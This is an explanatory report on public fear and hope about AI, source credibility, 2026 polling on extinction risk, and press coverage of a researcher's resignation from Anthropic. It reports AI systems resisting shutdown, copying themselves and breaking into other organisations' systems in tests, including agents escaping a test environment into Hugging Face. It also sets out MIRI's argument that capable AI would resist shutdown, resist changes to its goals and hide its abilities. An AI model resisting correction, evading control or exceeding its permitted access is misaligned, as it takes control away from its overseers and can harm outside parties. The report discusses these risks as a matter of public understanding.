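# Fear and worship of AI: public reactions and the credibility of institutions

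## What is claimed about AI's future, and why credibility matters

Since the 1960s, some mathematicians and computer scientists have predicted that machines will one day outdo people at every kind of thinking, and that human history will then change abruptly. Some of them expect human extinction, while others expect an end to disease, scarcity and even death. Both predictions have reached a wide public through books, newspapers, parliaments and sermons. Some people now see artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to human survival, and a few treat it as divine.

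The debate about AI's future often uses three terms. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The *singularity* is a predicted moment when self-improving machines change the world faster than people can follow. *Existential risk from AI* is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, for example by leaving people alive but never again with a say in what happens to them.

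### The fear and the hope

Both predictions rest on an idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good. He pointed out in a 1965 paper that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could also design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same again. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's online reference entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of the singularity to that paper.

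One of the bluntest arguments from there to extinction is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian non-profit that has studied the question for two decades and wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. AI will not stop at the human level. In three days the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the game to a strength that no human player could match. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add computing power far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain.
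2. A capable system will pursue its goals stubbornly. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which needs no human-like desires to change its plan at every obstacle and never ease off. A system able to finish long projects in the real world needs the same persistence. Almost any goal becomes harder to reach once people have switched the system off or changed its aims, so a capable enough system would tend to resist both, without any instinct for survival.
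3. Developers cannot reliably set those goals or check them. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They run a training procedure that adjusts a large network until its behaviour looks right, and good behaviour in training does not show what the system will aim at later. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat that now draws them to junk food.
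4. People lose control and cannot get it back. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would take resources that people need to live. This requires no wish to dominate, according to MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*; competence and a mistaken goal are enough. Developers would also have to succeed at the first attempt, because a failure could leave nobody to learn from it.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Other prominent figures give lower estimates, which sometimes vary. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, as calling 10% within twenty years a reasonable figure on one occasion and putting the risk above 50% on another. In 2023 Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that called reducing the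 risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Many sceptics find the fourth step, in which a machine escapes its makers' control, hard to accept. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks this leads them to dismiss the danger too soon. Nielsen sees the underlying problem as the power that superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create, whether or not any machine goes rogue. Loss of control can also be gradual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, which includes cases where people passively give control away as well as cases where systems actively undermine it.

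Only fragments of a loss of control can be observed today, such as AI systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves in tests. The Singapore document treats these as evidence about component abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. A review of such tests, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the case for loss of control as weakly plausible. It attributed the low rating to the immaturity of the tests and did not conclude that the risk is small.

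The hopeful prediction starts from the same ultra-intelligent machine. Good held that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted on organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If a shortage of clever thinking holds science back, a machine that supplies unlimited thinking could cure diseases, make goods almost free and perhaps halt ageing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued the case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), forecasting that people will merge with their machines and live as long as they choose. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology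 into five to ten.

Amodei also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The same person often holds both the fear and the hope, since both assume the same thing about how capable machines will become and differ only on whether anyone can direct them.

### Why the public has to judge the speaker

There is no precedent for either AI causing human extinction or AI ending disease. Doctors can test a drug on patients and geologists can count past eruptions, but no one has observed a superintelligence. MIRI holds that many of the problems do not appear in weaker systems, and that a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could strike. On this view, a year without signs of danger would not refute the prediction of extinction. The prediction that AI will end disease is just as hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the next system will do it.

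Governments face a similar difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Officials may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The report surveys the science and has contributions from more than 100 experts.

Ordinary listeners have less to go on. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) write in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* that when people cannot work out "what is true" about a scientific matter, they ask "whom to believe" instead. Their examples are nanoparticles and genes, which at least some specialists have observed. For superintelligence, listeners have to rely on specialists who have not observed it either.

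Credibility is how far an audience thinks a speaker knows the subject and is telling the truth about it. Its two parts are *expertise*, which means being in a position to know, and *trustworthiness*, which means being willing to say what one knows without distorting it for gain. The audience judges both, so a speaker can be right and still have no credibility.

The psychologist Carl Hovland and a group at Yale University drew this distinction in the 1950s, after an experiment that is still the usual starting point. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students a booklet of four articles on current controversies. Every student read about the same four topics, but the named sources varied. An article on whether a practicable atomic submarine could be built was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets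 and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Beforehand, about 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

The source's name made no real difference to how many facts the students learned, but it did change what they concluded. A net 23.0% of cases moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it was distrusted. The gap was widest, at 36% against zero, for the submarine article, a forecast about technology that no student could check. For an article on the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The study had only 61 students, so the results for single topics are shaky, but the main effect has held up better. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of research and found that the more credible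 source usually persuades more, though in some conditions high credibility is a handicap.

The effect also weakens over time. When Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later, the gap had faded, because the students tended to separate what they had read from who had said it. People can therefore come to accept a claim they first discounted because they distrusted the speaker.

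*Pravda* and Oppenheimer differed in both parts of credibility, so that experiment cannot show which part mattered. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, varied the two parts separately. They asked people to estimate the value of used cars using advice from sources who differed in mechanical skill and in whether they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. Much like a skilled mechanic who is the seller's friend, an AI company describing its own product has a lot of expertise but also a reason to slant what it says.

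Later researchers often divide trustworthiness into integrity (honesty and respect for the standards of the field) and benevolence (good will towards other people). When Hendriks and colleagues had 237 people rate the author of an invented science blog, the ratings fell into three groups: expertise, integrity and benevolence. But integrity and benevolence were more closely correlated with each other (0.63) than either was with expertise (0.51 and 0.37), so the older division into expertise and trustworthiness still describes much of the pattern.

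### Speaking against one's own interest

People usually put more trust in a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. Listeners expect people to say what suits them, so they cannot tell whether a self-serving claim is true or merely useful to the speaker. When the claim would hurt the speaker, self-interest does not explain it, and listeners infer that the facts must have been strong enough to overcome the speaker's motive to say otherwise.

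Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, found that arguing against one's own interest raised trust more than arguing against the interest of one's group. Students at Ohio State University read an opening paragraph by a finalist for a scholarship, who argued either that he deserved the money or that a rival did. He seemed more trustworthy when he backed the rival. Other students read a paragraph in which a Black writer favoured the children of alumni over minority students. That surprised them but brought no comparable gain in trust, perhaps because arguing against one's own group can look like disloyalty as well as candour.

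By that logic, an engineer who gives up a well-paid job to warn about AI should gain more trust than an executive who warns about the industry and keeps the shares. Trust also depends on whether the audience believes the speaker gives something up by warning. The Czech technology site Computertrends, in *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026), reports a recurring objection that such warnings help AI firms by setting them apart from competitors or shaping regulation in their favour. Listeners who accept this objection will see a warning as self-serving, even if others see it as a candid admission.

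Political research shows how strongly the speaker can affect whether people believe a claim. In 2010 a false rumour held that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested corrections from different speakers, first on a national sample of 1,701 people, according to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*. A denial from a Republican, who stood to gain from the rumour, could lead both Republicans and Democrats to reject it. Berinsky also found that repeating the rumour made it stronger, even alongside a correction.

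Earlier experiments that Petty and colleagues review found that people examine a speaker's arguments less closely once the speaker has gone against self-interest. The exception was people who enjoy thinking things through. A warning that goes against the speaker's interests is therefore easier to believe, even though the sacrifice does not make its forecast more accurate.

### Who speaks, and what they can lose

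AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind know the most, since they build the systems and see the results first. They also have the most obvious motive to mislead. Drug companies are in a similar position. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* cites focus groups in which some people treated drug companies as the official source on medicines, while others preferred government agencies and educational institutions because they saw them as impartial. When people don't believe a company, customers and regulators stop accepting its assurances that a product is safe, and nobody acts on its warnings that one is not.

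University centres have less inside knowledge than AI companies and fewer products to sell. Their academic titles also make them more credible. In the last of three experiments in *Authors’ academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, readers found science texts more credible when the author had high academic expertise. A centre that seems to speak for its donors loses that advantage, and probably its seat on advisory panels too. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, need companies to open their systems and ministers to act on the findings, so their test results won't change decisions unless they are believed.

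Campaign groups have no products or legal powers, so they rely almost entirely on persuasion, and a reputation for exaggeration leaves them with little influence. Churches claim no technical expertise, and their standing rests on the belief that they mean well. A church that passes on a false technical claim risks losing moral authority that it needs on other subjects. Most of the audience for all of these speakers hears them through the press. A newspaper that readers disbelieve loses those readers and weakens the sound warnings it carries as well as the poor ones.

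The groups making claims about AI's future overlap. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is a university professor, is affiliated with the non-profit LawZero and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The report's secretariat includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, and its reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This mix brings in expertise that no single institution has, but it also means that the same warning from a professor, a government office and a company may not represent three independent judgments.

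### A short chronology

- 1965: Good publishes "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".
- 1993: The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularises the term "technological singularity".
- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety issues its statement on extinction.
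- November 2023: Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Summits in Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025) follow.
- January 2025: The first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- February 2026: Anthropic drops a pledge to halt development if it cannot control the risks, as The Straits Times reports in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).
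- July 2026: OpenAI and then Anthropic disclose that their models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). At the end of the month more than 1,000 technology workers, Amodei among them, ask Washington to support a coordinated slowdown.
- August 2026: OpenAI halts training of its latest models for two weeks.
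- 8 September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction, and a month of alarm begins.

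## How many people fear that AI will end humanity

Five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, pollsters began asking people in six countries whether AI would destroy humanity. By the end of the month, one American poll had found that 73% of adults were worried about a threat to human survival. Yet in June, only 27% of American voters had told another pollster that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% had put AI among their two most important issues. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much over one summer. The pollsters asked different questions, and much of the disagreement about how frightened the public is comes from treating their results as answers to the same one.

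### The polls of September 2026

Politico's survey was the broadest. Between 13 and 15 September, the London firm Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, says the share who saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity ranged from 55% to 65% across the countries. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent. A Romanian report, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, gives figures close to two-thirds for the United States, France, Britain and Canada, so the lower figures come from Germany and Spain.

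The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) found that of 2,064 American adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Americans chose the most extreme answer more often than the six-country average of 12%.

Those three American groups add up to 63%, and the total spread more widely than the separate figures. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico describing the 63% as seeing "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. In a subheading of *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), The Express Tribune reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer, while 37% chose a more serious one.

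CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried about misuse (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). People with these worries do not necessarily fear extinction, because an AI system could harm people without threatening the species.

The highest figure, 73%, came from Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, which polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% had little or no concern. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist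 or a hostile government using AI, rather than AI acting by itself.

In a British poll by Opinium, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 37% wanted a pause in the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether. The combined 55% is close to the 51% of Britons who favoured a pause in Politico's poll, the highest share in the six countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported a rise in worry after a week of warnings.

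### Different questions, different numbers

All of these are closed questions, which offer fixed answers and introduce the idea of an AI catastrophe to people who may never have considered it. Even among these questions, small differences in wording are associated with large differences in the results.

YouGov first asked American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It surveyed 20,810 people, and repeated the question two years later (YouGov, 2025). Reuters/Ipsos asked instead about a threat to civilisation, in a poll described in Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). The American magazine The Argument asked voters whether extinction was likely and, separately, which issues mattered most to them (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). YouGov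 has also asked people in several Western countries to pick likely causes of extinction from a list.

| Poll | People and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20,810 US adults, April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Reason | 4,415 US adults, May 2023 | Whether AI could threaten the future of civilisation | 61% agreed |
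| YouGov | 1,112 US adult citizens, 27–30 June 2025 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | Adults in several Western countries | Top three likely causes of human extinction | 9–16% included robots or AI |
| The Argument | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said likely |
| The Argument | The same voters | Two most important issues | 6% included AI |
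| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Politico, in IRTAFAX | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries, same dates | The same | 55–65% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

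The word "concerned" does not separate how likely people think extinction is from how terrible they think it would be, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly answer "very concerned". In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%).

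That list was part of a retest. YouGov's first poll, earlier the same month, had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and had mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" before it reached the question on extinction. This could have primed people to give a gloomy answer. So YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April with a different design:

- It dropped the question on machine intelligence and moved the one about risks to the end.
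- It began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause.
- It listed AI alongside eight other threats.
- It let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did.

The result was 46% again, so the order of the questions had not produced the figure, though naming a specific cause may still have raised it a little. Before the pollsters named any threat, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. It is illogical to worry more about one cause of extinction than about all causes together, and YouGov treats this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it. Concern about AI exceeded general concern by only 3 points, about the poll's margin of error.

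In another survey, YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without mentioning AI. It found that 41% were concerned, close to the 43% who had said so about AI in June 2025. Much of the concern people report about AI ending humanity may be a general unease about where technology is heading.

Asking what AI "could" do raises the figures. In two polls about six weeks apart in spring 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI *will* end the human race and 61% believed that it *could* threaten civilisation. The second statement is easier to agree with because civilisation can collapse without humans going extinct, and a threat can come to nothing. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is even more hedged, which plausibly explains some of the gap between its 73% and YouGov's figures.

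Pollsters also get very different answers when they use the seemingly stricter word "likely". In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% called it likely, and in The Argument's poll the following June, 27% did. Differences in the answer options and in who was asked explain these results better than a change in opinion, which would mean that fear grew for two years and then halved in eight months, just as AI was making more news than ever. The Argument polled registered voters, who tend to be older than the adult population, and older Americans worry less about AI ending humanity.

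Few of these questions set a deadline, so they also count people who expect humanity to end only in the distant future. In YouGov's retest, 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, whatever the cause, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. Someone who expects AI to end humanity centuries from now is not agreeing with the warnings of September 2026, which were about the next decade or so.

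The figure drops sharply when people have to choose among several dangers. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to select up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In the Western countries where YouGov has used this kind of question, between 9% and 16% included robots or AI. Respondents still see AI on the list, but they have to compare it with other dangers. Someone concerned about AI can leave it out because three other dangers seem more likely to kill everyone.

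An open question removes that prompt as well, since people answer in their own words. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has used one since 2022. It asks people to name possible causes of human extinction and counts how many mention AI. This tests what people already have in mind, so it should give a lower figure than any question that supplies the answer. It is also useful for measuring change, because a rise in unprompted mentions means the idea has spread to people who did not have it before.

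Wording does not always matter, however. YouGov's retest included a small experiment on support for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. It randomly assigned people to a plain question, one that quoted the technology leaders who wanted a pause, or one that also quoted their critics. Support was 57%, 61% and 60% respectively, differences too small to be meaningful with a thousand people split three ways. The first poll, which used the version quoting technology leaders, found 69% in favour, 8 points more than the retest found with identical words a few days later. The arguments in the question had less effect here than whatever else differed between the two polls, such as the sample and the earlier questions.

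### Has the fear grown?

The safest comparison uses one firm and one question. YouGov's American series, with one matching survey from late 2024, runs like this:

- April 2023: 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race.
- November 2023: about 43%, if the percentages published in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) run in the usual order from most to least concerned.
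- November–December 2024: 36%, in a survey of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* summarises.
- March 2025: 37%.
- June 2025: 43%.

Concern fell by about 10 points over a year and a half, then regained most of that. The burst of attention that followed ChatGPT and the open letters of spring 2023 seems to have faded, which is a reason to be cautious about any single month of alarm. The recovery is also less certain than it looks, because the June 2025 poll has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had a similar margin, the 6-point rise is only just more than chance would produce.

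YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a split hidden by the national figure: concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These results are the best evidence that fear of extinction has grown, though they show growth only among liberals. The two measurements are three years apart, so they don't show how much of the rise came in September.

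Answers to broader questions about AI suggest that opinion was fairly flat in the year before the warnings. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. The rise had stopped by spring 2026, when a poll of 1,099 citizens that ended on 2 April found that 46% expected negative effects (YouGov, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, found that 50% were more concerned in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

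Unlike most polls, the report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania follows the same people over time, 1,241 Americans who answered in February–March and again in June–July. Across the two full surveys, the share expecting AI's impact on the country to be negative fell from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The survey could therefore detect a real shift in opinion, and people's views on local data centres shifted while their general view of AI stayed about the same.

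All of those surveys came before September's warnings, which a later section covers. Quinnipiac polled Americans both before and after the warnings. In late September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed from March. That question was about people's own lives, so it doesn't show whether fear of human extinction changed.

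Polls on the speed of AI development show how easily a difference between pollsters can pass for a change over time. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five from 2026:

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Too fast, or should slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | 55% |
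| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 77% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71% |

The four autumn polls, all taken within three weeks, differ by up to 22 points, so the 12-point difference between the Fox and Economist figures may not reflect a real rise since January. CBS asked what companies should do about the speed of research. Quinnipiac offered the options of stopping or slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason for the delay and implies that it would be temporary. That phrase probably explains much of the gap between the two results, 55% and 77%.

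It is harder to tell whether the alarm lasted into the winter. AP-NORC published its poll on 8 October but conducted the interviews in September. The later Economist/YouGov poll's 71% shows that worry about the pace of AI was still widespread almost four weeks after Coxon's resignation. But that poll did not ask about extinction, and one poll cannot show whether worry was still rising or had begun to settle. Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63% cannot show a trend until the same firms repeat the same questions. Concern fell between 2023 and 2024, which is a reason to expect it to fall somewhat again unless new events keep the subject in the news.

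### Politics, age and country

In 2023, fear of extinction by AI barely differed by political affiliation in the United States, and conservatives were if anything slightly more worried than liberals. More than one pollster has found that this has since changed. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence that AI will act in the public interest fell among Democrats from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, and rose among Republicans from 45% to 56%. The national figure stayed at about 46% throughout, so the total alone would not have shown these shifts.

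The polls on the pace of AI fit this pattern. In Fox's January poll, 64% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too quickly, a gap of 10 points. In the autumn the gap was 22 points in AP-NORC's poll, 23 in The Economist's and 27 in CBS's. A pollster's wording tends to push both parties' answers in the same direction, so the gap between them is a better guide to change than the totals. The parties were similarly split on how serious the risks are. In a poll of 18–21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious.

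Party leaders may have contributed to this. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China, and Hendrix notes that Democrats attacked his resistance to regulation in the midterm elections. Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already support. The argument over a slowdown cannot be the whole cause, because the Rutgers figures had already crossed by August.

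Trump voters and Democratic voters differ less on whether AI will destroy humanity. In Politico's poll, 17% of each group thought it almost certainly would. Adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk brings the totals to 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Democratic voters. The two groups disagree more about what to give up for safety. Nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not let other countries get ahead in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, according to IRTAFAX.

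Young people are more afraid of AI than old people. In YouGov's 2023 retest, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern about nuclear weapons and world war, dangers that older people had lived with for decades, did not differ by age. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AP-NORC also found more worry about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60.

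In two surveys, people more familiar with AI were more concerned about extinction. In 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Heavy users were more positive about AI's effect on the country, however, with 29% expecting a negative impact in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, compared with 54% of non-users.

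These results are compatible. Frequent users in 2023 were probably younger than average, and young people worry more. A person can also, without contradiction, find a tool useful, expect it to do good over the next ten years and still think that a far more powerful version might be fatal.

The share of people who fear that AI will end humanity varies less by country than by which question is asked. YouGov has found English-speaking countries more negative about AI than western European ones. Politico's poll partly supports this. The share seeing at least a moderate risk was lower in Germany and Spain than in the United States, Britain and Canada, but in France it was as high as in the English-speaking countries. All these countries are rich. Most people in the world live in countries with lower incomes, where the balance of hopes and fears about AI may be different, so a majority in six Western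 countries does not establish a majority worldwide.

### Fear that changes little

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. Pollsters use the term *salience* for how much an issue matters to people compared with their other concerns. AI's low salience in this poll suggests that it is nowhere near dominating the next election.

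Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly one in fourteen of the people who thought AI would probably end humanity named it as a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes both ratios rough, but a belief that should outweigh every other political concern seems to have had almost no effect on people's priorities.

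One possible explanation is that a danger stays theoretical while voters see no sign of it in their own lives, as Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a discussion of the results. Some people may also answer "likely" to express a general dislike of AI rather than a real forecast. Others may believe the forecast and feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up the film *The Terminator* when AP-NORC's poll came out and told the Los Angeles Times there was nothing he could do to control AI. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

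The magazine's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. The cost of living and health care can be a person's top two issues without making everything else trivial. People treat control of AI as important when pollsters ask only about AI, but it is no longer a priority when AI has to compete with other issues. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

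The Argument ran its poll in early summer, before the security incidents of July and the warnings of September. How much people care about an issue can change faster than what they believe about it. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls gave little idea of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters in the same way.

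Behaviour is a stronger test of fear than opinion. Almost one in four Britons told Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC. The great majority had cut down rather than stopped. About a third of 18- to 34-year-olds had done one or the other, which is consistent with American polls that found greater fear among young people.

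This is weak evidence that the warnings changed the behavior of millions of people within weeks. People often misreport their own habits, and they are even less reliable about the causes. A question that mentions the warnings also encourages anyone who is using chatbots less to give the warnings as a creditable reason. Usage records from before and after September would be much stronger evidence.

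American data also show that AI use can fall without a wave of warnings. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share of adults who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in February–March 2026 to 16% in June–July, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. The later survey was taken weeks before Coxon resigned. Some of the Britons who in September blamed the warnings for their reduced use may have cut back anyway.

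## How the press reports warnings of catastrophe

Most people who heard about Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 probably never read what he wrote. They learned about it from a headline, a television clip or somebody else's summary. These accounts often left out what people needed to judge the warning: who believed it, which AI systems it concerned and what Coxon wanted done.

### From a resignation to a presidential reply

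Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics, spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He started at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported his departure on Tuesday 8 September, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026).

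Coxon's interview with the newspaper was measured in places. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he had found Anthropic's safety work sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together. He feared that matters could be out of control by the end of 2027.

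He was blunter in his posts on X, where he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the more hopeful rest of the thread. In July, agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coxon called this a "warning shot" that might make American laboratories more willing to sign agreements on the pace of development. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, and urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

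Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. By 04:24 GMT on Wednesday, still Tuesday evening in California, the journalist Yashar Ali (2026) had combined their posts in a short note on Substack.

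Hubinger then clarified in a post that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The Associated Press (AP) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, in a story that Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). If that figure came from X's public counter, which records how often a post appears on a screen, the number of people reached was lower. The investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang were among those who responded, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026).

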